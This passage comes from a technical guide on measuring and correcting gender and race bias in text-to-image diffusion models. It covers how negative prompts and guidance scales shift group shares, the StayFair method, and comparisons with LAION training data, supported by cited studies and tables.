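3. Generate an unpushed image from each tuning seed, then push all of them at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, from step 5 to step 15 of 30.
4. Keep the two or three best strengths and vary the starting step, for example 0, 3, 5, 8 and 11. For Dynamic Negative Guidance, also vary the temperature and the maximum probability. For Concept Removal Guidance, vary the threshold.
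5. For each setting, plot the share of men who became women against the average change in the images that already showed women. CLIP similarity to the unpushed image is a convenient measure of change.
6. Choose the gentlest setting beyond which the conversion rate stops rising much. Use that rate to work out how many images to push, and confirm the resulting shares on the second set of seeds.

The plot in step 5 adapts Koulischer and colleagues' comparison of related and unrelated negative texts. Images that already show women need no correction, so any large change to them is unnecessary damage.

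The log-odds rule suggests that pushing every image at the strength that happens to give 50% women would produce a fragile balance.

The images themselves usually show which setting is wrong:

| What the images show | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Still a man, with small changes to hair or clothing | Push too weak or too late | Raise the strength, or start earlier |
| Men where the unpushed images showed women | Push too early | Start a few steps later |
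| Large changes to images that already showed women | Push active where it isn't needed | Lower the strength, or add a threshold |
| The laboratory fades or the person disappears | Negative text overlaps with the main prompt | Shorten the negative text, or use Perp-Neg |
| Blurring, harsh colors or distorted faces | Push too strong | Lower the strength or the maximum multiplier |

The settings need retuning for each model. Choi and colleagues used a threshold of 30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 75 for SDXL and 0 for Stable Diffusion 3. For Stable Diffusion 3, they also had to give the current prediction 64 times as much weight.

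## Keeping group shares stable when the guidance scale changes

Many image tools let users change the guidance scale, so a bias correction needs to work across scales, but one tuned at a single scale often fails at others. A higher scale usually increases the dominant group's share. A model that draws equal numbers of men and women at a scale of 7.5 may draw quite unequal numbers at 2.5 or 12.5.

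### One model, many shares

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept each trained model fixed and varied only the sampling settings. They trained small models on deliberately skewed image sets. In Biased MNIST, each handwritten digit usually has its own background color. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, 95% of the young people are women and 95% of the old people are men. For a more realistic test, they gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". In each case they measured how often the stereotypical pairing appeared, such as an old man or a male lawyer.

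Raising the guidance scale made the pairing more common. It appeared less often than in the training data with low scales and few steps, and more often with high scales. The same model can therefore reduce or amplify a bias, depending on its settings.

Using more sampling steps also increased the skew. Going from 6 steps to 250 raised the stereotypical share of lawyers from 94.9% to 98.7%, which cut the minority share to about a quarter of what it was. The smallest batch had 673 usable images, too many for chance to explain the difference. An image quality score levelled off early while the skew kept growing, so the later steps added bias with little visible benefit. In the small models, the number of steps made a difference only when the sampler also added fresh noise during sampling.

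Fresh noise produced fewer unusual images, though Roos and colleagues had expected more. This happened only in the middle of the process. They suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to the stereotypical pairing, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave one. They didn't test this hypothesis directly.

In one failed experiment on Biased MNIST, the color paired with the digit 9 was grey, which is also the average of all the background colors. At a high guidance scale, grey backgrounds disappeared from the 9s, although 90% of the training 9s had them. Guidance pushes images away from the blank prediction, which in this model was an average over all the digits and so leaned toward grey. An attribute that appears in most training images can still become rarer under guidance if the blank prediction contains even more of it.

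### Splitting the bias in two

Kim and colleagues separate the effect of guidance from the skew that was there before it:

total bias = model bias + guidance bias

model bias = share at the reference scale − target share

guidance bias = share at the chosen scale − share at the reference scale

For an ordinary model, the reference scale is 1, where guidance has no effect. For an already debiased model, it is the scale at which the model was balanced.

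Suppose the target is 50% women, and a prompt produces 40% women at a guidance scale of 1 and 25% at 7.5. The model bias is −10 points and the guidance bias is −15, for a total of −25. Retraining the model to produce 50% at one scale removes the model bias there, but the share can still drift at any other scale.

The two parts of the bias can also have opposite signs. Kim and colleagues found occupations where a higher guidance scale moved group shares closer to parity. Removing the guidance bias for those occupations would increase the total bias.

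### When the ratio survives guidance

In the ideal case, guidance changes how probable each image is according to a score:

f(x) = p(x given the prompt) / p(x given the blank prompt)

The score is high for images that fit the prompt much better than they fit the blank prompt. Raising the scale from 1 to w multiplies the probability of each image by f(x)^(w − 1). The ratio of women to men then becomes:

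ratio at scale w = ratio at scale 1 × [average of f^(w − 1) among women / average of f^(w − 1) among men]

The ratio survives at every scale if the scores have the same distribution in both groups, because the two averages are then equal whatever the power. Kim and colleagues borrow the name Strong Demographic Parity for this condition, from research on fair classifiers. In symbols, for every threshold c and at every noise level:

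P(f ≤ c | woman, prompt) = P(f ≤ c | man, prompt)

Two groups with equal average scores can still end up with unequal shares, because raising the guidance scale favors the group with the most extreme examples of the prompt, even if its typical member fits no better. Suppose a prompt gives equal numbers of men and women at a scale of 1. Every woman's image scores 2, while half the men's images score 1 and half score 3, so both groups average 2. At a scale of 7.5, each woman's image gets a weight of 2^6.5, or about 91, while the men's images get an average weight of (1 + 3^6.5) / 2, or about 632. The generator then produces about seven men for every woman.

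The proof covers the ideal distribution, which real samplers don't reproduce. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes a simple example by Bradley and Nakkiran in which guided sampling provably gives a different distribution from the ideal one. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Bradley and Nakkiran also showed that the results of two common samplers, DDPM and DDIM, differ from each other under guidance. Kim and colleagues prove that the condition works for an actual sampler only under strong assumptions, including data that follow a bell curve, and they treat it as approximate for real networks.

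Their best evidence for the condition comes from the older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier supplies the score. They could train that classifier directly, so they added a penalty for differences between the distributions of its scores for men and women. They generated celebrity faces at eight guidance scales, with 256 images per scale and six seeds. For "smiling", the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across the scales fell from 20.6 points to 3.5. For "blond hair", where the training data are far more skewed, it fell from 39.2 to 12.4. Two standard ways of making the classifier fairer left gaps of 11–12 points for "smiling" and 29–33 for "blond hair".

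### Shifting the blank prompt

Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to retrain. The text-to-image version of their method, StayFair, changes the blank prompt instead. It moves the blank prompt's embedding, the numbers that the text encoder produces for it, along a line between "male" and "female":

new blank = E(blank) + α × [E("female") − E("male")] / length of that difference

Here E is the text encoder's output. A negative α moves the blank prompt toward "male" and a positive α moves it toward "female", while the main prompt stays the same.

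Moving the blank prompt toward "male" produces more women, because guidance subtracts the blank prediction. The log-odds rule from the discussion of negative prompts shows the size of the effect. It can be rearranged as:

guided log-odds = log-odds(prompt) + (w − 1) × [log-odds(prompt) − log-odds(blank)]

The guidance scale appears only in front of the last bracket. If the prompt and the blank prompt favor men equally, the bracket is zero and the scale has no effect. The table applies the rule to a prompt that gives 90% men without guidance.

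| Guidance scale | Ordinary blank prompt (45% men) | Blank prompt shifted to 90% men | "Man" as negative prompt (98% men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 62% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% | 23% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 90% | 1% |

StayFair is in effect a mild negative prompt with adjustable strength. Its α can take any value, whereas the word itself determines the strength of a typed negative prompt such as "man".

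The table also shows that, under the rule, a shifted blank prompt can give parity at one scale or the same share at every scale, but not both unless the prompt was already balanced without guidance. StayFair aims for the same share at every scale, so it preserves a 90% majority as readily as an even split. A negative prompt that happens to give parity at one scale would lose it when the user changed the scale.

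Kim and colleagues offer two ways to choose α. StayFair (Search) generates images at several scales to find the value that makes the share vary least. StayFair (Estimate) needs only ten images of a new prompt, five at the lowest scale and five at the highest. It counts the women in each set and looks up a value that worked for prompts with similar counts.

The marker tokens in the shifted blank prompt have to sit in the same positions as those in the texts "male" and "female"; image quality suffered when the positions differed. Values of α don't transfer between models, because their encoders represent text differently.

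### How much bias remains

The main test used the prompt "A photo of the face of a …" with 33 occupations. For each occupation, Kim and colleagues generated 100 images at each of five guidance scales and repeated this with three seeds. The scales ran from 2.5 to 12.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 1.5 to 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 1 to 5 for FLUX.2. They used CLIP to label gender in the images. The table shows the distance from parity at each occupation's worst scale, averaged over the occupations.

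| Model | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 43.0 points | 36.6 points |
| FLUX.2 | 44.3 points | 36.0 points |

On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women fell from 15.9 points to 8.4, and the average distance from parity fell by 6.7 points. Measures of image quality and prompt match barely changed.

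These are real improvements, but most of the bias remains. A distance of 44.3 points corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6, and a distance of 36.0 points to about 86 to 14. Someone who asked FLUX.2 for a picture of an engineer would probably not notice the difference. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the worst-case figure hardly changed. Kim and colleagues point out that they tested this model only at guidance scales of 2.5 and above, and most guidance bias arises at lower scales.

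Part of the remaining range may be chance. If the batches were independent, a model with a constant 14% share of women would still show a range of about 8 points across five batches of 100. Reusing the same starting noise at every scale would reduce this variation. The Search results may also slightly overstate the improvement, because Search chooses α partly by the range on which it is then scored. The test on unseen prompts avoids this problem, and its gains were smaller. On Stable Diffusion 3, the range fell from 9.9 points to 8.6 with Estimate and 7.8 with Search.

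For race, they sorted people into four groups. For each occupation, they chose a direction between the group whose share guidance increased most and the group whose share it reduced most. On Stable Diffusion 3, the range fell from 20.2 to 16.0 and the worst total bias fell from 53.0 to 49.9. One direction can't correct four shares independently, which may be why so much bias remained.

Kim and colleagues also applied StayFair to two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been debiased at a guidance scale of 7.5. One was Shen and colleagues' retrained model, and the other was edited with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which rewrites the layers that connect text to the image. Across scales, the share of women varied by 19.3 points in the retrained model and 13.2 in the edited one. StayFair narrowed these ranges to 9.4 and 7.6 points and lowered the worst bias by 3.1 and 1.2 points, respectively.

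Kim and colleagues tried debiasing the model at many scales instead of one, either by picking scales at random during debiasing or by making a separate version for each scale. With UCE, these methods left ranges of 13.7 and 30.6 points respectively, no better than debiasing at a single scale.

Another option is to subtract the prediction of a weaker model given the same prompt. Both predictions then lean toward the same gender, so the bracket in the log-odds rule should be small. Kim and colleagues tested a related technique, perturbed-attention guidance, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its range was only 6.4 points, close to StayFair's, but its images matched the prompt less well (a CLIP score of 25.4 against 27.6).

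### The blank prompt's own bias

Guidance amplifies male and female majorities unequally. Kim and colleagues compared the share of women at low and high guidance scales for 100 pairs, each combining one of the 25 occupations with US workforce figures and one of four prompt templates. On FLUX.2, guidance amplified the real-world majority in 96.2% of the pairs where men hold most of the jobs (50 of 52), but in only 39.6% of the pairs where women do (19 of 48). When it did, the majority's share rose by an average of 18.2 points for men and 13.1 for women.

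The blank prompt seems to be the cause. Kim and colleagues plotted each pair's share of women at the high scale against its share at the low scale. If guidance affected both genders equally, the curve would cross the line of no change at 50%. It crossed at 63% on FLUX.2 and 61% on Stable Diffusion 3.

Under the log-odds rule, guidance leaves a share unchanged only when the prompt and the blank prompt have the same share. A crossing at 63% therefore implies that the blank prompt produces about 63% women. Guidance subtracts this lean toward women, so it pushes every prompt toward men. The table shows the rule's predictions for FLUX.2.

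| Women at a scale of 1 | Women at a scale of 5 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 55% | 25% |
| 63% | 63% |
| 70% | 89% |

A 70% majority of men grows to almost 100%, while a 70% majority of women grows to 89%. A slight majority of women becomes a majority of men. The measured shifts were much smaller but followed the same lopsided pattern.

An intervention supports this explanation. When Kim and colleagues shifted the blank prompt toward "male", the crossing moved from 63% to 50% on FLUX.2 and from 61% to 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. The difference in amplification on either side of the crossing shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7 on FLUX.2, and from 3.8 to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3. More than half of the difference remained on FLUX.2, so the blank prompt can't fully explain it there.

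The evidence is weaker outside FLUX.2. On Stable Diffusion 3, guidance amplified the majority in 75.0% of male-majority pairs (39 of 52) and 70.8% of female-majority pairs (34 of 48), and the gap between those rates could easily be chance. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was even less consistent, and a higher scale sometimes increased the share of women even for prompts that drew mostly men. Shares for different templates of the same occupation could also move in opposite directions. Some workforce majorities are also very small, with men making up 50.6% of scientists in these figures and women 50.7% of photographers.

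Still, given this finding, an empty negative prompt probably works as a mild negative prompt against women on these models, even though it looks neutral.

### Fair Diffusion and Weak Guidance drift in opposite ways

Methods that assign a gender to each image also depend on the guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested two of them, Fair Diffusion and Weak Guidance, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Weak Guidance adds a gender direction to the prompt's embedding for part of the generation process. Fair Diffusion drifted away from gender parity at high scales, while Weak Guidance did so at low scales.

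The difference comes from the formulas. Fair Diffusion adds a push of fixed strength, set to 4 in this test, to the ordinary guidance. At a guidance scale of 2.5, the push is 1.6 times as strong as the guidance. At 12.5, it is about a third as strong, and the original skew begins to return. Weak Guidance puts the assigned gender into the prompt, so guidance exaggerates it along with everything else in the prompt. At a low scale, guidance exaggerates the prompt only a little, and the assigned gender often fails to appear.

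To combine these methods with StayFair, Kim and colleagues shifted the blank prompt away from the gender assigned to each image. Subtracting the shifted prompt then promotes that gender, and the effect grows stronger as the guidance scale rises.

| Method | Average distance from parity | Worst | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | 6.8 | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| Fair Diffusion with StayFair | 4.6 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
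| Weak Guidance | 9.7 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Weak Guidance with StayFair | 4.7 | 8.4 | 5.6 |

Even without StayFair, both methods came far closer to parity than StayFair did alone on the same model, where the worst distance from parity was 30.8 points. The prompts differed slightly, but not enough to explain a gap that large. Assigning a gender to each image is the main correction for someone who wants equal shares, and adjusting the blank prompt can keep that correction working when the guidance scale changes. Raising Fair Diffusion's strength along with the scale might have a similar effect and is easier to try.

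### A test across scales

Anyone who plans to release a corrected model should test it at every scale that users can select:

1. Pick five scales that span the permitted range, including both ends and the default.
2. Choose at least 200 seeds and use the same ones at every scale. Keep the sampler, the number of steps and the prompt wording fixed.
3. Generate the images with the correction switched on, and count each group at each scale. Do this separately for each occupation and template.
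4. Report the worst distance from the target as well as the range. A model that draws 95% men at every scale has a range of zero.
5. Compare the lowest and highest scales seed by seed. Suppose that, out of 200 seeds, 44 change from a woman to a man and 12 change from a man to a woman. The net drift is 32 images, or 16 points, with a margin of about 7 points.
6. Repeat the comparison between the smallest and largest number of steps on offer, since a quick preview and a final render may have different shares.

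With 200 independent images per scale, a stable model near parity would still show a range of about 8 points across five scales, so a small range is no cause for concern. If the shares drift more than that, the simplest remedy is to narrow the range of scales users can choose. Alternatively, the developer can measure the conversion rate at each scale and adjust the fraction of images to push accordingly, or shift the blank prompt and run the test again.

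## What steering shows about bias learned from training data

Steering does not change the model's weights. If steering away from "man" produces a convincing picture of a female scientist, the model had already learned to draw one, and the bias is in what it draws by default.

Successful steering is weaker evidence about the training data. Diffusion models can combine concepts, so a model that has seen many women and many firefighters may be able to draw a female firefighter even if it has seen very few. The strength of the steering doesn't measure the bias in the data either, because it also depends on the guidance scale, the wording and the timing.

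### Reaching minority groups from a neutral prompt

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for starting points from which a neutral prompt already leads to the rarer gender. Their "mode test" has three steps:

1. Generate images with a prompt that names the rarer gender, such as "A photo of a female CEO".
2. Add random noise to each image.
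3. Remove the noise again using the neutral prompt, "A photo of a CEO".

They evaluated 1,000 images for each of four professions, and the rarer gender appeared more often than it did from ordinary random noise. They conclude that the noise has "minority regions" where the starting points that lead to that gender are clustered.

Some trace of the first image must survive the added noise, which may be a simpler explanation for the result. If the noise had erased the image completely, the new starting points would be ordinary random noise and the share couldn't have risen. The test therefore shows that a trace of an image of a woman is sometimes enough to overcome the default for "a CEO". This is a weaker finding than showing that ordinary random noise contains large regions of this kind.

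In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the text encoder's output for the neutral prompt. The dominant group's share fell for both gender and race, although the images also matched the prompt less well. The noise doesn't favor any particular group, so the prompt's encoding probably contributes much of the skew.

The correction method, Weak Guidance, picks a gender at random for each image. It subtracts the encoding of a blank prompt from the encoding of "female" or "male" and adds the difference to the prompt's encoding. It adds this difference only from the end-of-text marker onward, in the positions that pad the prompt to a fixed length, so the prompt's words keep their original encoding. The software uses the altered encoding for the first generation steps, then alternates it with the original.

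The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the rarer gender in 1,000 images per profession.

| Profession (rarer gender) | Training images | No steering | Weak Guidance | Fair Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO (women) | 15.0% | 3.0% | 38.9% | 45.2% |
| Doctor (women) | 40.8% | 8.1% | 33.4% | 50.2% |
| Pilot (women) | 30.4% | 15.0% | 40.8% | 73.9% |
| Technician (women) | 31.2% | 0.7% | 16.4% | 55.3% |
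| Fashion designer (men) | 24.0% | 7.8% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Librarian (men) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| Teacher (men) | 37.0% | 22.2% | 49.2% | 20.5% |
| Nurse (men) | 11.2% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 16.2% |

Both methods reduced the average distance from parity from 40.3 points to 16.7. Fair Diffusion was much better at adding women than at adding men, which supports the earlier suggestion that it converts images at different rates in the two directions.

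Kim and colleagues chose these professions largely because the gap between the first two columns was wide. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of bias amplification than it looks, and the table can't show how common such gaps are.

Weak Guidance also worked less well on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average distance from parity fell only from 48.1 points to 34.9, which still means a split of about 85 to 15. The tests covered only gender and race, in a few professions. The defaults can also reverse between versions. Kim and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3 draws nearly all CEOs as women.

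### Finding out why a push failed

Weak Guidance raised the share of men among generated nurses only from 0.7% to 3.9% because it steered too weakly, not because the model can't draw male nurses. When the prompt specified a gender, the unsteered model drew that gender almost every time across the eight professions. Fair Diffusion also produced four times as many male nurses as Weak Guidance did.

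Researchers should distinguish between four causes. The first test in the table requires the least work and should come before any conclusion about the training data.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Name the group in the prompt, without steering | The group appears reliably | A bad push |
| Replace the words with reference photographs, as ITI-GEN does | Photographs work where words fail | The text encoder lacks the concept |
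| Name the group in other jobs and settings | It appears there, but not in the original combination, or another attribute always changes with it | Entangled data |
| Name the group in many settings, and try photographs too | The images are poor or nearly identical throughout | Thin data |

These tests can also mislead. The same generator drew bald women when given a plainly worded prompt, so ITI-GEN's failure to draw them came from its reference photographs. The "No Beard" failure may have come from the wording or the labels.

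Training data is most likely to be sparse for combinations of attributes. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had annotators label 35,347 people in images from Google Conceptual Captions, a dataset collected automatically from the web. The labels "man" and "White" appeared together 13,651 times, and "woman" and "Black" only 823 times. Dividing those 823 among many occupations and activities leaves few examples of each.

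In entangled data, both attributes may be common but tend to occur together. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) analyzed 79,902 faces from LAION-5B, the web collection that was the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. Women were over-represented among people under 30, and men among people over 30. (The dividing line was 40 when ages were estimated with DeepFace, so the exact age is uncertain.) A model trained on these images could learn to associate women with youth, and steering it away from "man" might then make the people in its images younger too.

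*BiasIG* tries to distinguish bias caused by sparse training data from bias caused by learned stereotypes, using only a model's outputs. It compares pairs of prompts with opposite connotations, such as "rich" and "poor". If a model draws too many White people for both, that suggests sparse data on other groups, whereas too many for "rich" and too few for "poor" suggests a learned stereotype. On a scale where 50 is neutral and higher scores indicate learned stereotypes, all eight models scored between 62.5 and 65.7. Fair Diffusion lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 64.0 to 58.3, so most of the excess over 50 remained. These scores are a useful clue, but the benchmark doesn't check its explanations against the training data, and a model can have both problems.

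In some newer generators, a language model processes the prompt under built-in instructions, called a system prompt, before image generation begins. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) converted the processed prompts into readable text and found that their demographic details agreed with the images 64% of the time. Removing the system prompt greatly reduced the number of words related to demographic bias. For these generators, it makes sense to repeat the demographic count without the system prompt before attributing bias to the image network.

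### Comparing the outputs with LAION

Stable Diffusion's training data are public, so researchers can check whether a skew in the generated images was already in the data. Friedrich and colleagues searched LAION-5B for images that CLIP rated as similar to "A photo of the face of a …" for more than 150 occupations. They found 1.83 million images with recognizable faces and compared the gender shares with those in the unsteered images from their Fair Diffusion experiment.

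The generated images amplified the training skew for 56% of occupations, matched it to within 4 percentage points for 22%, and reduced it for 22%. For example, the skew for "coach" was about the same in both sets, while "designer" was less skewed in the generated images. The typical occupation was further from parity in the generated images than in the training data, but occupations varied widely.

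The boundaries between these categories are approximate, because 250 images per occupation are too few to sort occupations reliably using a 4-point band. The search method may also have affected the baseline. If CLIP scores images of men as better matches for "engineer", the search will tend to return a higher share of men than exists among the dataset's engineers. This would make the training data look more skewed than it is and hide some amplification.

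Friedrich and colleagues also tested CLIP's associations directly. For each image of a person, they calculated its average similarity to images about one topic, such as science, minus its average similarity to images about another, such as arts. They compared the results for men and women. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, and a positive number means images of men were closer to the first topic.

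| Topics | Men and women | White men and Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Science and arts | 0.63 | 1.48 |
| Engineering and caregiving | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| Career and family | 0.58 | 0.99 |

All but the last result (0.99, p = 0.1) were significant at the 5% level. The larger differences in the second column suggest that race and gender associations compound each other.

But this test compares images with other images, while Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, finding that the text encoder places "nurse" closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". *LightFair* (2025) also finds that the text encoder introduces bias, which the noise-predicting network then amplifies. Friedrich and colleagues, however, say it is difficult to attribute the shift between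 training data and outputs to any one component.

### The amplification paradox

Image generators can appear to exaggerate a skew in their training data, which is odd because they learn to match that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that much of this apparent exaggeration comes from comparing short, neutral prompts with detailed training captions.

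Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In one sample, 68% of the captions for female mechanics specified gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose a dataset contains 80 male mechanics and 20 female ones. At those rates, the captions without gender words describe 56 men and about 6 women. A model that learned the data perfectly would then draw a woman about 10% of the time for the prompt "a mechanic", even though women make up 20% of the mechanics in the dataset.

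The same explanation applies to the earlier engineer example, in which the share of women fell from 25% in the training data to 10% in the output. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions specified gender but only 10% of the rest, and the model's output matched the share in the group whose captions most resembled the prompt.

Seshadri and colleagues tested 62 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four prompt templates and 500 images per template. They measured amplification as the generated images' distance from parity minus the training images' distance. They then made the training captions increasingly similar to the prompts.

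| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Most similar, without gender words | 4.35 points |

About a third of the original figure remained after both corrections. This remainder ranged from 1.11 points for the template "A photo of the face of a …" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of a …". For two of the four templates, the remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

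Using the training captions as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. That figure understates the problem, because many of these captions specify gender and the model nearly always follows them. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, still small but significantly above zero.

The cause of the remainder is unclear. Guidance may contribute, since it can add its own skew. CLIP may too, but Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate its effect because its training data aren't public. Their averages also exclude occupations where the skew changed direction between the training data and the output.

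Seshadri and colleagues' argument weakens the 56% figure from the LAION audit, because Friedrich and colleagues didn't exclude images whose captions specified gender. But the outputs are no less skewed, and someone who types "an engineer" still gets 10% women. The argument mainly affects the remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which could help even if the images stayed the same.

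### How well the data predict the skew

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive test of the link between training data and output. They used software to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear.

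For thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", researchers calculated the share of women in training images whose captions contained the word. They then generated up to 100 usable images per category with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and compared the share of women in those images with the share in the training data. A linear fit explained 64% of the variation between categories for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. Categories that lean female in the training data usually lean female in the output.

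A model that exactly doubled every skew in its training data would fit a straight line perfectly, so the result is compatible with amplification and doesn't mean that the data cause 64% of the bias. The researchers also had to assume that LAION-400M resembles the LAION-5B subsets used to train these models. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who weren't White.

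A separate study of outputs suggests that occupations are an unusually extreme case. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran 3,217 neutral prompts through five Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5 models and kept about 2.3 million images. For everyday objects, such as "a person and a pillow", the share of women clustered around 40%. Most occupations produced almost only men. Women appeared in about 1% of the images for construction jobs but 96% for nursing jobs. Activities also varied widely, from 3% women for mowing to 88% for baby care.

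The five models had broadly similar gender patterns, and the larger ones were not noticeably less biased. Similar training data could explain this, but the study measured only outputs. However, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that models' defaults can differ. For neutral prompts, the model Hunyuan generated about 90% Asian faces, while most of the others over-represented White people. The paper suggests that each developer's design and training choices matter more than the region a model comes from.

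The choice of reference statistics also affects whether a skew counts as amplification. *BAFIS* (2026) found no increase in bias relative to German labor statistics, whereas earlier comparisons with US figures did.

### What steering leaves in the model

Steering can help establish whether a model can draw a group and whether it favors another when the prompt is neutral, but it can't identify the images or captions that produced this default. The direct test would be to retrain the model without a chosen group of images and see how the outputs change, but this takes a lot of computation for a large generator. *GUDA* (2026) approximates this test by making a trained model "unlearn" a group of images, but its experiments cover artistic styles and types of object, not demographic groups.

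Other methods test for the association inside the network. *FairFlow* (2026) runs two prompts that differ only in gender or race from the same seed, then copies one layer's internal values from the second run into the first. If the first image then looks more like the second, that layer carries information about the attribute. This can show where a model processes gender, which counting the men and women in steered images can't.

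An image generator can still associate a profession with one group after the mix of people in its images has been corrected. *BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Faklaris et al., 2025) measures how much the image regions linked to a demographic word overlap with those linked to a profession. It reports that existing corrections can narrow the gap between groups while often leaving this overlap in place. Overlap is an imperfect measure of bias, since a person's gender and job both show in the same face and clothes. But steering does leave the association in place, because it adds a term to the calculation that produces the image and doesn't change the weights that link "scientist" to men. Without that term, the same seed and settings produce the same image of a man as before.

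Learned associations can also return while a correction is active. *How Bias Binds* (2025) added clothing and colors to prompts about professions and found that two existing debiasing methods became ineffective. Balanced results for "an assistant" therefore don't guarantee balanced results for "an assistant wearing an orange hat", so it is useful to test both prompts.

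## Side effects to check for and harms that remain

A correction meant to change who appears in an image can also change that person's clothes, home or workplace. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Stable Diffusion drew men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. Earlier correction methods produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the material and style of the houses, so that some groups appeared with run-down homes. Counting the men by race would show an improvement, even though the correction had added a link between race and poverty that contradicts the word "successful".

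### Changes to clothing, setting and occupation

Entanglement causes these side effects, as with ITI-GEN's link between baldness and men. Park and colleagues measured such changes on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 36 occupations and 160 images per occupation. Their harder prompts also named a setting, such as a workshop for a carpenter. They generated each image with and without the correction using the same seed, masked out the people and compared the backgrounds pixel by pixel.

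The table shows their results for race on the harder prompts. An imbalance of 0 means four groups appear equally often, and 1 means every image shows the same group. The background column gives the typical change in brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, calculated from the published signal-to-noise scores. In the last column, 1 means the whole image is the same as the uncorrected one.

| Method | Imbalance | Background change | Similarity to uncorrected image |
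|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.55 | – | – |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.41 | 33 | 0.801 |
| Shen and colleagues' retraining | 0.37 | 38 | 0.771 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.23 | 52 | 0.584 |
| Entanglement-Free Attention | 0.06 | 10 | 0.958 |

Among the three older methods, those that improved balance more also changed the background more. Interpret Diffusion adds the same direction across the whole image, and Park and colleagues report that it often lost details that identify an occupation, such as a doctor's stethoscope.

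Their own method, Entanglement-Free Attention, mostly avoids this trade-off. It adds a small trained module for each group to the layers that connect text to image patches. During training, a penalty discourages the module from changing anything when the prompt names its group. When the prompt names a different group, the module learns to restore its own group inside the outline of the person, and a second penalty discourages changes outside that outline. During generation, the software picks a group at random and no longer needs an outline. A version that handles gender, race and age together takes 3.98 seconds per image instead of 3.69.

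The table doesn't include negative prompts or Fair Diffusion, so its figures don't show how much either would alter an image. A test by Park and colleagues comes closer. They ran two versions of Concept Algebra, a method that edits only the part of the representation linked to a chosen concept. When the concept was "person", the gender imbalance on simple prompts was 0.59 and the typical background change was 22. Naming "female person" and "male person", as Fair Diffusion does, cut the imbalance to 0.02 but raised the background change to 28.

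Steering only the areas inside people's outlines protects the background but not their clothes, which lie inside the same outlines. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön use such outlines to steer each person in a group separately. In their examples, nurses, housekeepers, sheriffs and construction workers kept their work clothes. *FairFlow* has similar examples for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. However, selected examples can't show how often a method fails. Nizam and Davis say they didn't test whether naming a group also changed clothing, setting or expression.

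A reviewer can check for this kind of damage without special software by generating pairs of images from the same seeds, one with negative conditioning and one without. Raters who don't know which image is which then score each setting from run-down to wealthy, with the people covered. If the scores fall when the conditioning replaces a White man with a Black man, but not when it leaves a White man in place, the conditioning has introduced a stereotype. The same comparison works for apparent age.

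### Lower quality and pictures with no people

The average loss in image quality can be small. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) tested several corrections, generating 30,000 images from ordinary captions with each. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fair Diffusion lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, from 26.42 to 26.03, and raised a measure of distance from real photographs from 0.532 to 0.586.

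These averages may understate the effect on pictures of people, since Park and colleagues found that about half the images for a similar set of 30,000 captions contained no people. Scores also depend heavily on the implementation. For Unified Concept Editing on the same base model, Gaintseva and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 18.10, which suggests badly broken images, while Park and colleagues measured 25.14.

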